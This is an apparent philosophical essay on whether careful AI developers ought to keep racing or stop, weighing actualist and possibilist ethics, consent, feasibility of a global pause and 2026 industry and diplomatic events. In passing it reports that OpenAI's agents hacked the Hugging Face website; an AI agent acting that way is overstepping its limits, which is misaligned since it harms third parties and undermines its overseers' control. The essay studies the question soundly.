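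The comparisons are less helpful for judging whether AI fits the pattern. A candidate who stays in a race doesn't make the election come sooner, but an AI company that keeps building may bring dangerous AI closer. A country that keeps its nuclear weapons may deter an attack, but Plan C doesn't depend on deterring rivals from building. The Twitter comparison is closer in one respect, because each person who stays makes the site a little more attractive to others, much as each developer may add to the race. Alexander himself says that none of the comparisons is perfect. Pace thinks joining the race is more like raising a second militia to overthrow a government before a drug cartel can.

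### The argument as actualism about other people

Neither Amodei nor Alexander has to say that a global pause is impossible. Their argument can do without step 4 of the argument for building, which said that cooperation is not an available alternative. In its actualist form it goes roughly like this:

1. A developer ought to choose the option that would in fact lead to the least risk, given what other people would do.
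2. If this developer stopped, its rivals would go on building.
3. The resulting risk would be higher than if this developer had kept building.
4. So this developer ought to build rather than stop.

The comparison is between a world with this developer and one without. In the simplest version, rivals act the same way in both. Actualism doesn't require that, so treating their behavior as fixed is an extra assumption about the facts.

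A simple model shows what premise 3 requires. Suppose that whoever reaches dangerous AI first determines how risky it is, and that if the careful developer stops, a rival will certainly get there first. Let

- d be the difference in care, meaning the risk if a rival gets there first minus the risk if the careful developer does and uses its lead as promised;
- q be the chance that the careful developer gets there first if it builds;
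- u be the chance that it then uses its lead as promised;
- s be the risk that its building adds by speeding everyone up.

If a developer that wastes its lead is no safer than a rival, building is less risky than stopping when

q × u × d > s.

With figures like those in the earlier two-developer model, a rival's AI carries a 20% risk and the careful developer's carries 10%, so d is 10 points. If each is equally likely to finish first and the careful developer will certainly keep its promise, building reduces the risk by 5 points, to 15%. If it has only a 60% chance of keeping its promise, the reduction is 3 points. A speed effect of 4 points would then make stopping safer, even though the developer would be more careful than its rival if it kept its promise.

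Amodei's argument adds a benefit that the model leaves out. Suppose Anthropic's example led rivals to build safer AI, cutting the risk from a rival's AI from 20% to 18%. Even with no chance of building it first, Anthropic would reduce the overall risk, as long as speeding up development added less than 2 points. His version therefore doesn't need a large lead. He says in a footnote to the November essay that the Race to the Top still works to some extent for a company that isn't ahead.

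But in this version, competitors' conduct depends partly on Anthropic's. Someone who thinks that Anthropic changes its competitors' behavior by example can't just assume they would ignore its decision to stop. Amodei could answer that competitors gain recruits and customers by copying a safety practice but would lose them by halting too. That is reasonable, but it is a claim about what competitors would do and needs its own evidence.

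### A duty to build

The original argument removed one objection to building. The actualist form has the stronger conclusion that a careful developer would be wrong to stop if continuing would keep the risk at 15% rather than 20%.

The conclusion also applies to individuals. A safety researcher whose replacement would care less ought to stay in her job, even if she wants to leave, unless she could do more good elsewhere. Someone with enough money and skill to start a more careful AI company might be obligated to do so if the company would reduce risk more than the added competition would increase it. Because developers have to rely on their own estimates, every company that believes, rightly or wrongly, that it is the most careful will conclude that it has this duty.

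Amodei's language sometimes suggests a duty, as when he writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Alexander explicitly argues only that careful companies are not obligated to stop. But if he is right that their stopping would make catastrophe more likely, an actualist would say they are obligated not to stop.

Many people will find this hard to accept, because we usually think that a person may refuse dangerous work even if someone worse will take the job. Someone who wants to show only that building is permissible could say that people have a special reason not to impose risks themselves, which is strong enough to make stopping acceptable but too weak to make it compulsory. This is a natural view, but it concedes a lot to opponents of building. Both sides would then have to settle how strong the reason is, and anyone who thinks it is stronger will conclude that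 a careful developer is not permitted to build.

The duty also depends on which options the developer compares. The argument above compares building with stopping for good, but a developer could also build more slowly, pause for a few months to see whether anyone joins, or work only on making its existing models safe. An actualist has to consider these options too. On Jackson and Pargetter's theory, a developer might be obligated to build rather than stop, and also to pause conditionally rather than do either. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, says that Alexander's conclusions fail against limited or conditional pauses, and the argument as stated here doesn't rule out such pauses. Anthropic's six-week delay is a small example of an option in between, and an actualist would want to know why six weeks is better than six months.

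### What the argument has to assume

A developer that appeals to this argument must really be more careful than whoever would otherwise be ahead. That rival may not be the least careful one. If Anthropic stopped and another fairly careful American company took the lead, d might be only 1 or 2 points, even if the gap between Anthropic and the least careful developer was very large. The difference must also be in what the developers would do, so a company that believes in safety but cuts the same corners as its rivals under pressure has a d of zero.

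In *Three Points About AI Safety*, Decker (2026) explains why a company might need a lead over its competitors to develop AI carefully. Decker is an economics blogger who also opposes SURA. (The company Mechanize sponsored the post, though he says his views are independent of it.) Developers can reduce the risk by monitoring training more closely or by delaying when something looks dangerous, but both take money and time. A company with competitors close behind and little market power can't do much of either. He thinks that if the leading companies paused now, the trailing ones would catch up, and companies would then adopt riskier strategies.

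This makes the assumption about speed harder to defend. Pushing harder improves a careful company's chance of getting there first, but it may also speed up everyone else, so q and s tend to rise together. Amodei recognizes this tension, which is partly why he refuses to treat the Race to the Top as a sprint. Plan C is more exposed to the problem because its first step is to race. Its defenders need to show that rivals would be moving almost as fast anyway.

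The lead also has to be long enough for the work the developer plans to do. Suppose a company expects to be four months ahead when its AI becomes dangerous, but needs a year to make it safe. The lead allows time for some safety work, but not for producing the safe AI that Plan C is supposed to produce. The company also has to use those months for safety rather than to get further ahead or make money. Its judgment about whether it would do so is partly a forecast of its own later conduct, like Procrastinate's.

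Finally, the argument doesn't excuse a developer from working for an agreement. Both men say cooperation would be better, and their reasons for building apply only while it is missing. An actualist will tell a developer to build and also press for a verifiable pause, if it can do both and pressing would make a pause more likely without weakening the fallback much. Alexander's remark about trying one's hardest to strike a bargain sets a similar standard, which a company doesn't meet if it appeals to the failure of cooperation without having tried to bring cooperation about.

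## The case for stopping whatever others do

On September 8, 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was too weak for the pressure they were under, though he didn't call it fake. He said that researchers there could see the dangers but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped, and that private companies shouldn't be making such a decision alone.

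Someone who sympathizes with Coxon might think it's wrong to impose such a risk on people who haven't agreed to it. Or she might distrust the reasoning that keeps his colleagues at work, because every company can use it. Or she might expect his resignation to do some good by changing what other people do. Advocates of stopping often offer all three reasons at once, but a forecast that rivals will keep building affects each differently.

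### Imposing a risk without consent

In moral philosophy, a constraint is a rule against doing something that holds even when breaking it would prevent other people from doing the same thing on a larger scale. The relevant constraint here forbids imposing a risk of death on people who have not agreed to it, even to stop someone else from imposing a larger one. In the earlier example of two developers, this constraint requires A to stop, even though A thinks the risk of catastrophe is 20% if B builds alone and 15% if A builds alongside B.

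Bernard Williams gave the best-known example of this kind in "A Critique of Utilitarianism" (1973). George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, and his wife has to support the family, which is hard on their small children. An older chemist offers him a decently paid job in a laboratory that does research on chemical and biological weapons. George says he can't take it because he opposes such weapons. The older chemist replies that the laboratory won't close if George refuses, and that the job will go to a keener man who would push the research faster. A utilitarian should tell George to accept, since his family would be better off and the research would go more slowly. Williams thought many people would wonder whether that could be the right answer at all.

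Williams's own explanation was mostly about George. He objected to what he called negative responsibility, the idea that a person is just as responsible for what he fails to prevent as for what he does. If so, George would be as responsible for the keener man's research as for research he did himself. Williams also thought it an attack on George's integrity to expect him to give up his deepest convictions whenever other people's plans made that useful.

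This may be a good reason for a researcher to refuse a job, but people whom an AI company endangers probably don't care much about its researchers' integrity. Their complaint is that nobody asked them. *rcc's Shortform* (rcc, 2026) quotes the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, as saying that "the public never agreed to the risks". Mowshowitz says he isn't a deontologist, someone who thinks that some acts are wrong even when they have the best results. But he thinks that building something that might kill everyone looks evil by a deontologist's standards.

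The constraint can't forbid every risk of death, because people impose small ones on strangers whenever they drive. Any workable version has to allow risks that are very small, or that people impose on each other for mutual benefit under rules they broadly accept. Building risky AI is unlikely to qualify for that exception. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, told Coxon in a reply that he personally puts the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%.

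The constraint isn't possibilist, because it doesn't require A to act as though B might stop. It applies even if A is certain that B will build. It is also compatible with actualism, which allows things other than risk to make an option bad. An actualist who accepts the constraint would reject the first premise of the actualist argument for building, that a developer should choose whatever would in fact lead to the least risk.

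### The reply that it makes no difference

Jonathan Glover's "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975) gives a consequentialist's answer to cases like George's. People who say "it makes no difference" may mean that their own contribution is too small to matter, or that someone else will do the same thing if they don't.

Glover rejects the claim about small contributions with a story about bandits. A hundred bandits raid a village, and each steals one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. On a later raid, each bandit takes a single bean from every bowl instead. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, but they all go hungry as before. So a harm too small to notice still counts as a fraction of the total. Suppose a company's 1,000 researchers together add one percentage point to the risk that everyone dies. If they contribute equally, each adds a thousandth of a point,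 or about 80,000 expected deaths in a world of 8 billion people.

The claim that someone else will do it is harder to dismiss, and a consequentialist has to check whether it is true. George's presence might make the laboratory more respectable, or he might become keener on the work once he was there. But if the facts are as the older chemist describes them, George should take the job. Glover considers Alexander Solzhenitsyn's remark that a lie may come into the world, and even rule it, but not through him. Consequentialists object that someone who holds to this when his refusal makes things worse puts his own clean record ahead of other people's welfare.

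The objection is especially strong for AI, because the developer and its rival would endanger the same people. Constraints seem most compelling when someone would sacrifice one person to save others, as when a surgeon kills a patient for his organs. If A's estimates are right, A sacrifices nobody by building, because building lowers the risk for everyone. A is therefore more like Jim in Williams's other story than like the surgeon, since the captive whom Jim would shoot will die anyway. Williams thought that Jim probably should shoot.

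A defender of the constraint can accept this about Jim and still object to A. In Williams's story, the captives understand the situation and are begging Jim to accept the offer, but the public has not begged any company to build. The figures of 15% and 20% are also A's own, and A has a great deal to gain from believing them. It seems reasonable to allow an exception when building would make everyone it endangers safer and they agree to it. But a developer that relies on this exception has to ask them, perhaps through their governments, and not build if they refuse.

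### A plan that both sides could use

Vitalik objects to the reasoning behind Plan C, Alexander's fallback in which careful companies race ahead and use their lead for safety. His test, which comes from the Golden Rule and Kant, is to treat other people in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. He also cites one of Alexander's older essays against him. "Guided by the Beauty of Our Weapons" called logical debate an asymmetric weapon because it works better for people who are right, and violence a symmetric one because it works just as well for the bad side.

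Vitalik thinks Plan C is symmetric, because any company or country that thinks well of itself can reason the same way: powerful AI is dangerous and we are the good side, so we had better get there first. He compares Plan C with a jingoistic post by an American tech entrepreneur and finds that, despite the difference in tone, they come to much the same thing in practice. He doesn't accuse Alexander of bad faith, but he worries that both sides in a conflict can be sincere, and can even both have a good cause, as Catholics and Protestants believed they had in their holy wars. According to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company*, he expects that if several laboratories adopted such a plan, each would see the others' decisions as dangerous, and an arms race would follow.

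The two-developer example supports him. The rule "build if you are the more careful developer" leads both A and B to build, because each thinks it is the more careful one. Even if they applied the rule correctly and only A built, the risk would be 10% by A's estimate, compared with 1% if both followed the rule "stop".

However, the risk would also be 1% if both developers followed Regan's rule, under which each is ready to stop and does so if the other is ready too. Regan's rule and "stop" differ only when the other developer is going to build anyway. A can't work out what to do when B won't follow a rule by asking what would happen if everyone followed it. So Vitalik's test counts against Plan C, but it doesn't show that a developer should stop whatever others do.

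Some conduct that few people condemn also fails the test. Supporters of both American parties can reason about the lesser evil as Alexander does, and two nuclear powers can each refuse to disarm first. A plan that fails the test is therefore probably best treated as suspect rather than automatically wrong. If both sides can sincerely say "we are the careful ones", their sincerity is no reason to believe either of them, and a company that says this owes outsiders evidence they can check.

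This part of the case for stopping comes closest to possibilism about others, because a developer's plan is judged by what would happen if everyone did their part, even if they won't. The warning about an arms race, by contrast, is a prediction about how rivals would actually respond to a company that widened its lead, and an actualist should take that into account.

### The second militia and the second nuclear state

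Pace answers Alexander's comparisons to wars and elections with some of his own. In one, the reader governs Mexico and learns that drug cartels are arming to overthrow the state. A group of citizens is also arming, to overthrow the government first, arrest the cartels and restore democracy. Pace asks whether a government that disrupts the cartels should reward the citizens' group or arrest its members too.

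In another, the reader runs Goodistan, a country in a world where firing more than 100 nuclear weapons would cause human extinction. Badistan is secretly building enough of them to take power by threatening everyone with extinction. Thirdistan finds out and races to make the same threat first, planning to disarm Badistan afterwards. Pace asks whether Goodistan, having foiled Badistan, should reward or punish Thirdistan. He clearly expects the reader to want both Badistan and Thirdistan stopped.

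These cases differ from Alexander's in who is endangered. Ukrainian soldiers mainly endanger an invading army, and a Democratic candidate who stays in a race doesn't threaten anyone's life. Thirdistan threatens everyone, including the people it means to protect, and its good intentions don't seem to give it the right to do that.

But Pace also gives the reader the power to stop both sides. Goodistan can deal with Badistan by itself, so Thirdistan's plan is unnecessary. In Alexander's cases, nobody can make the worse side stop. If Goodistan were helpless, some people would think better of Thirdistan, though many still would not. So the examples of the militia and the nuclear state are better guides to what governments should do about careful developers than to what those developers should do while governments fail to act. Alexander could agree that governments should stop everyone, since a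 global pause is his first choice.

Pace's final example is about an employee whose company has been working on AI safety while a competitor builds a doomsday device. The company now plans to build one too, on the grounds that its people are more upstanding and slightly smarter about safety. Should the employee stay, or quit and condemn both companies? This choice is close to George's, and people who think George should take the job will probably think the employee should stay.

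### What a resignation can change

According to the argument from effects, people who refuse to build risky AI and explain why make others more likely to slow down. This argument doesn't depend on a moral constraint against building it or on a rule that applies to everyone.

Coxon's resignation is the best recent test of this. Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) reports that 100 million people saw his posts. According to *Scoop* (Mills 2026), he gave up his equity to leave, which made it harder to dismiss his warning as self-interested. Hubinger publicly agreed with him the next day, and added that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to have one. Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team two weeks earlier to join METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems. He writes in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI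 companies accountable* (2026) that Coxon's resignation made him want to explain his own departure sooner. *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* (Thompson 2026) describes dozens of politicians around the world calling for new safety rules.

This is good evidence that one researcher can change a public debate, but a politician calling for rules doesn't mean that a rival company will delay a training run. OpenAI's agents had also recently hacked the website Hugging Face, which gave the public another reason to pay attention. A tenth resignation would presumably attract less notice than Coxon's did. People listened to him partly because he had worked at these companies, so his example supports leaving more than never joining.

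Mowshowitz thinks resignations like this obviously work. He agrees with Alexander that an extreme campaign to stop unilaterally could weaken Plan C, but expects reasonable versions to help even Plan C on balance. In the earlier illustration, the campaign reduced humanity's chance of survival from 54% to 47.5% because it made Plan C less likely to succeed. If it instead raised the chance of survival under Plan C from 50% to 51%, the overall chance would be about 57%. Mowshowitz also accepts that the world as a whole should both work for a pause and prepare for failure, but he doesn't think this means each person or group has to do both.

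In October, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio appealed directly to researchers in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026). He grants that there are real reasons to stay, since insiders have far more information and resources than the public. But he thinks safety work inside the companies isn't doing enough to slow a dangerous race. He rejects the argument that the United States has to reach self-improving AI before China, and he rejects each American company's belief that only it would use such AI morally. In his view, neither country is prepared to build AI safely, and neither are any of the companies.

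That may be true, but it doesn't quite answer the argument for building. Two developers can both be unprepared even if one would cause a 20% risk and the other a 10% risk. Benton's account gives more reason to think their risks are similar. He says that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety, and that it is partly luck that Anthropic hasn't had an incident as severe as the attack on Hugging Face. Coxon likewise told Mills that companies under pressure to race have to cut corners. Decker has a similar view of competition but concludes that careful companies need a bigger lead. Whether Decker or Benton is right depends largely on whether a company with a bigger lead would use it to improve safety.

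Bengio also offers researchers another place to work. He founded LawZero, a nonprofit trying to build AI that is safe by design, and says that Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to its work. He has an obvious interest in recruiting for it, but he is right that researchers have options besides staying in their jobs or doing nothing. Actualism seemed to give a careful researcher a duty to stay unless they could do more good elsewhere, and they might be able to do that at LawZero or METR.

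So the argument from effects is actualist, and it differs from Amodei's and Alexander's only in its forecast. Suppose that if A stops, there is a chance r that this leads B to stop too. The risk if A stops is then 1% with probability r and 20% otherwise, or 20 − 19r percent on average. That is below the 15% risk from both building when r is above 5/19, or about 26%. If stopping and building are the only options, an actualist who thinks r is 40% ought to tell A to stop, and one who thinks it is 10% ought to tell A to build.

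Coxon's description of his colleagues suggests how a pessimistic forecast can sustain itself. In *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic* (Booth 2026), he says they had accepted that the race was happening and thought the best they could do was make their own work as safe as possible. Each takes it as given that the others will stay, and one departure may well change little. But a company couldn't train its next model if most of its researchers left together. Researchers at the same company also work in one place and can talk to each other, so they meet Dietz's condition for a joint obligation much more easily than rival companies do.

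### If the stop changes nothing

Now suppose that A stops and B ignores it. By A's estimates, everyone then faces a risk of 20% instead of 15%. If a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people, the extra five points mean 400 million more expected deaths. Alexander's objection to stopping unilaterally is strongest in this case. The argument from effects fails because stopping didn't influence B, and Vitalik's test doesn't cover how to respond to a rival that ignores the rule. The constraint still applies, but it seems to require A to increase the risk to the same people whose consent A is supposed to respect.

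A defender could reply that the victims' complaint would be against B, which killed them, and not against A. Perhaps so, but it is hard to believe that this matters more than 400 million lives. Most philosophers who accept constraints think they give way when enough is at stake, and 400 million lives would be enough if any number is.

The better reply is to ask how A could know that it was in this situation. The five points depend on A being more careful than B, using its lead as promised and not speeding B up much, and on B ignoring a stop. If the constraint puts the burden of proof on whoever imposes the risk, A has to convince people who don't work for it that all of this is true. Bengio gives a reason to insist on outsiders when he says that for years he believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence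 also makes it harder for that company to show that its lead would be worth much. Unless A can make its case, nobody knows that stopping would leave people at greater risk, and the constraint still applies.

A can also limit the damage if its stop changes nothing. The pause that Irving proposes ends if nobody else joins, so A would lose some of its lead but wouldn't be out of the race for good.

Accepting this reply means giving up an unconditional stop. It allows a developer to build if the developer can prove that doing so makes everyone safer, and a pause that ends when rivals refuse to join depends on what others do.

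## Whether states cannot cooperate or only will not

People who argue for building forecast that states won't agree to stop, and conclude that an agreement isn't an available alternative. That conclusion would follow if states couldn't agree, as Amodei's word "infeasible" suggests. The actualist version of the argument doesn't need this stronger claim, but the claim matters for how we judge governments, because a government that can't make an agreement does nothing wrong by failing to make one.

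### Estlund on unwillingness

The political philosopher David Estlund argues that people's unwillingness to do something doesn't by itself show that they have no obligation to do it. *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy* (2011) argues against the view that a theory of justice must be false if it asks for more than human beings will ever bring themselves to do. Estlund grants, for the sake of argument, that nobody is obligated to do what they can't do, but he denies that "won't" implies "can't". His example in *Precis of Utopophobia* (2020), a summary of his book on the subject, is dancing like a chicken during a lecture, which he could easily do but certainly won't.

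Estlund holds that a person is able to do something if and only if she would usually succeed if she tried and kept trying. A man who cares so little about his neighbor that he will never try to help her is still able to help her. But nobody is able to draw the jack of hearts from a shuffled deck, although someone might.

A harder case is Bill, who dumps his garbage by the side of the road. He has no phobia or compulsion, but he is so selfish that he can't bring himself to stop. Estlund thinks it would be silly for Bill to claim that this frees him from the obligation to stop. The excuse would be no better if every human being shared it.

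Estlund's argument suggests that a competitive nature doesn't excuse great powers from holding back, just as selfishness doesn't excuse Bill, however many people in line behind him share it. That seems right about a government that simply wants to win. But if one state stops building AI while others continue, the risk might be higher than if it had kept going, whereas Bill makes the roadside a little cleaner by taking his garbage to the dump, whatever the people behind him do.

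Estlund accepts that forecasts can matter to practical decisions. He takes no side on whether Professor Procrastinate should agree to write the review, and he calls an institutional proposal "worthless" if it ignores how people will actually behave. But he claims that a society may be obligated to build certain institutions and comply with them, even if people won't comply and it therefore ought not to build them. In *Replies to critics*, Estlund (2020) gives a reason to keep the obligation to do both. If justice were only a matter of what we ought to do given how people will behave, a society with the best institutions for coping with widespread, vicious racism would simply be just. Similarly, building AI carefully might be the best response to states that refuse to agree, but it wouldn't follow that those states had done everything they ought to do.

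### Who would have to try

Estlund's test is harder to apply to a group of states, because no one can try on behalf of all of them. He assumes that a society can meet a standard only if each person in it could do what the standard would require of them. If we extend this to states, each one's part in a pause might be to halt large training runs on its territory and admit inspectors. Governments can presumably do both. But the condition is only a necessary one, so meeting it doesn't show that states can pause together.

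Stemplowska (2016), in *Feasibility*, explains why a group may be unable to do something even if each member can do her part. If everyone physically able to touch their nose tried to do so next Tuesday, they would all succeed, so the simple test implies that billions of people can do this together. Stemplowska finds that implausible, because they have no way to decide on it, tell one another about it or coordinate. In another of her examples, two people in separate rooms can save a life only if they press buttons with the same number, and each has 1,000 to choose from. Each can press any button, but if they can't communicate, they could save the life only by luck.

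She proposes that a group can do something if some set of incentives, one for each member, would make the members likely to do their parts. They must also be able to know their parts without learning them from the offer of incentives. She makes an exception for people who refuse because they think the act is wrong. The incentives need only be conceivable, so a promise of immortality would count. An act can therefore require a great sacrifice, such as giving up a lead in AI, and still be feasible. Only difficulty counts against feasibility, such as the difficulty of finding a hidden data center.

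By this standard, the United States and China are in a much better position than the two people with the buttons, because their diplomats could work out what a pause would require of each country. A permanent ban covering everyone who might ever build dangerous AI is more like the case of the noses. Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, describes a "collective fatalism" in the industry, the belief that somebody will eventually invent any technology that is possible. That belief is a reason to doubt an indefinite pause, but a much weaker reason to doubt a two-year pause among the few states where companies train the largest models.

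Distrust can make a group unable to act. Lawford-Smith (2012), in *The Feasibility of Collectives' Actions*, asks whether the German army could have overthrown Hitler. It had the weapons and was close to him, but informers were everywhere, the penalty for treason was death, and no soldier knew whom he could trust. A soldier who began to plan a coup would soon have confided in the wrong person. Lawford-Smith concludes that the army probably couldn't have done it, even though nobody was physically holding the soldiers back. States are not in this position with AI. Stopping alone might be dangerous, but a government can openly propose an agreement at little risk and make its own stop conditional on the other side's.

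The answer also depends on whose ability is in question. Stemplowska distinguishes whether everyone can touch their nose from whether she can get everyone to do it. Anthropic can't make the United States and China stop building risky AI. The American government can't make China stop either, but it can make an offer and keep its own side of a bargain. The two governments together can stop, so they can't truthfully say as a pair that a pause is beyond their power, though a company can. Lawford-Smith adds that when a group has a duty, each member's share of it includes trying to persuade the others. If the group can't succeed without every member, a member is released from doing her part only if she reasonably believes that someone else won't do theirs.

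### Will, trust and means

A state may stay out of an agreement because it doesn't want one, because it doubts the others would keep it, or because nobody yet has the technical means to make it work. Actualists and possibilists should treat these obstacles differently.

Suppose the American government knew that China would honor a pause and could check that it did, but refused anyway because it wanted to win. This is a lack of will, and by Estlund's test the government is able to agree. If agreeing and complying is the best course open to it, possibilists say it ought to agree. Actualists will usually say the same, because signing is not a worse option just because the government is about to refuse. Actualists and possibilists disagree if the government would cheat after signing, and signing and cheating would be worse than not signing. Actualists would then say that it ought not to sign,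 while possibilists would say that it ought to sign and comply. On either view, a company may take the government's refusal as given, unless the company could do something to change it.

Suppose both governments would gladly stop if each were sure the other would too. On the earlier figures for two careful developers, if the United States thinks there is a 30% chance that China will stop, it should estimate the risk of catastrophe at 13.5% if it builds and 14.3% if it stops, so building looks slightly safer. If it thinks the chance is 50%, the figures are 12.5% and 10.5%, and it ought to stop. An actualist should therefore care a great deal about inspections, shared accident reports and anything else that would make each side moderately more confident that the other will stop. A possibilist has a further reason to recommend these measures. She judges a government by the best course it could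 carry out, which may include years of work to build trust, even if the government would lose interest after six months. An actualist will recommend starting that work only if six months of it would be better than nothing.

Suppose nobody can detect a secret training run. Then a verified pause isn't available for now, and both actualists and possibilists have to leave it off the list of options. This case comes closest to justifying the claim that states "cannot" cooperate. But two states could still agree to stop, though they would have to trust each other because neither could check.

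A lack of means can also be temporary. If states could develop a reliable verification method in two years, it might be best for them to develop it and then agree. A possibilist would tell each government to start on its part now, provided the others would do theirs. An actualist would also ask whether that government would finish the work and use it, much as she asks whether Procrastinate would write the review.

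### The evidence from September to December 2026

The best evidence of willingness to cooperate comes from companies. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the heads of four rival American developers endorsed a slower pace within about nine hours on September 12. After Dario Amodei published his essay that morning, Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work.

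The companies gave up little by making these statements. Congressional elections were 51 days away, and Berkowitz suggests that putting safety first in public may have been the companies' only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Altman did go somewhat further. He said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do, and ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that he promised outside evaluators the kind of access Anthropic had offered. But neither step is a slowdown. The heads of Nvidia and Meta want to go ahead at full speed, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

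Martin attributes the companies' reluctance to slow down partly to a lack of trust. He says they see a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. In a strict prisoner's dilemma, however, assurance wouldn't help. If assurance is what they lack, their situation is closer to that of the two careful developers, and being able to check on each other could change what they do. Martin also says that both are preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars, which gives them a strong incentive to keep going. That incentive is a problem of will, which verification wouldn't remove.

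The White House has been less willing than the companies. ABC News lists pushback from President Trump among the obstacles to slowing down, and says the White House doesn't want the United States to lose its edge over China. In September Trump brought executives together to sign an agreement, but The Brussels Times reports that it was mainly about self-regulation. This looks like a lack of will, though distrust may explain part of it. A government that wants to stay ahead for its own sake will refuse to slow down alone, and so will one that fears China would cheat, but only the fearful government should have a reason to accept a pause that each side can verify.

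American officials can coordinate with other governments on AI when they want to. In November, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), the United States and eight partners agreed to protect AI technologies and supply networks from risks involving China. But the accord's purpose suggests that these nine governments have little trust in China, whose consent a global pause would need.

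It is harder to say what China would accept. Berkowitz writes that nobody there is having the same "we'd-better-stop moment", but this is a journalist's judgment, not a statement of Chinese policy. China's Foreign Ministry accused Amodei of fearmongering in response to his warning about what would happen if China took the lead. The accusation is evidence of distrust, but it doesn't show whether China would join a pause that also bound the United States. Plan A considers it plausible that China would.

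On November 9, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security at a meeting that President Macron hosted. The countries were France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain, and the companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral (Stanciuc 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. The companies promised shutdown mechanisms and outside testing, but the signatories set no shared limits on risk. The Call is weak evidence that anyone is willing to stop. The missing signatures are some evidence of unwillingness, though a government might decline to sign for many reasons.

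Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) has more to do with the means of cooperating. It says that no state, company or international organization can manage all the risks alone. It calls for urgent results on verification, and its signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with shared technical standards and tools. If they follow through, a later agreement will be easier to check, even for states that haven't signed the Call.

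Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. He also wanted credible ways to evaluate powerful systems and more openness about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries needed common methods to evaluate and verify risks, as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports. He pointed to a new international scientific panel that gives every country the same evidence.

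Guterres can't commit any state to anything, so his call is little evidence of whether states are willing to cooperate. He proposes common methods of evaluation, which would give states some of the means they lack, and shared evidence and accident reports, which might make governments less suspicious of one another. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) describes a modest starting point of agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight. States could adopt all of this without pausing anything. If they miss his deadline, that won't by itself show that they were unable to meet it.

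### What a low probability is worth

As of early December 2026, the evidence suggests that a global pause is unlikely. The American government seems unwilling to agree to one, the two main powers distrust each other, and the tools for checking compliance still need work. But governments could change their policies and engineers could improve the tools, so this doesn't show that a pause is impossible.

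An actualist needs to know how probable a global pause is, so calling it "impossible" doesn't help her. Suppose she puts the chance at 5% and uses the earlier illustrative figures, which give humanity a 90% chance of survival with a pause and a 50% chance without one. The possibility of a pause then adds two percentage points to humanity's overall chance of survival. In a world of 8 billion people, that is 160 million expected lives, which she would leave out of her calculation if she rounded 5% down to zero.

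She also shouldn't use one probability for every agreement. According to ABC News, Amodei thinks a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses of AI is the most feasible, followed by required testing before release, and then a speed limit on self-improving AI.

A developer's decision depends on how much its own conduct would change the probability of a pause. If its public support for a treaty raised that probability from 5% to 6%, it would save 32 million lives in expectation on the same numbers, and the developer would have to weigh that against any harm to its fallback plan. If nothing it did could change the probability, the 5% would give it no reason to campaign for a treaty, even though a pause would still be possible.

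## What rivals would do if one developer stopped

To decide whether a developer ought to stop building, an actualist needs to forecast what its rivals would do if it stopped. A developer that appeals to its rivals' behavior usually starts instead from what they are doing now, while it builds too. They are building, and will probably still be building next year if it continues. The two forecasts can differ completely. A rival that builds only because it fears falling behind will go on building as things stand, but it might stop if the developer it fears stopped first.

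### How likely a rival has to be to follow

In the earlier example of the two careful developers, A estimates that the risk of catastrophe is 1% if both stop, 10% if only A builds, 20% if only B builds and 15% if both build. Assume that B will keep building as long as A does, and let p be the chance that B would stop because A did. As in the argument from effects, a permanent stop is then safer than building when p is above 5/19, or about 26%. The threshold is fairly low because A's stopping lowers the risk by 14 points if B follows and raises it by only 5 if B doesn't.

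Now suppose A only pauses for a few months and will resume if B doesn't join. A failed pause uses up some of A's lead, which we can suppose adds one point of risk. The expected risk in percent is then

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 16 = 16 − 15p,

which is below 15 when p is above 1/15, or about 7%. If a failed pause costs c points instead of one, p has to be above c/(14 + c). With a cost of two points the threshold is 12.5%, and with a cost of five it is 26%, the same as for a permanent stop.

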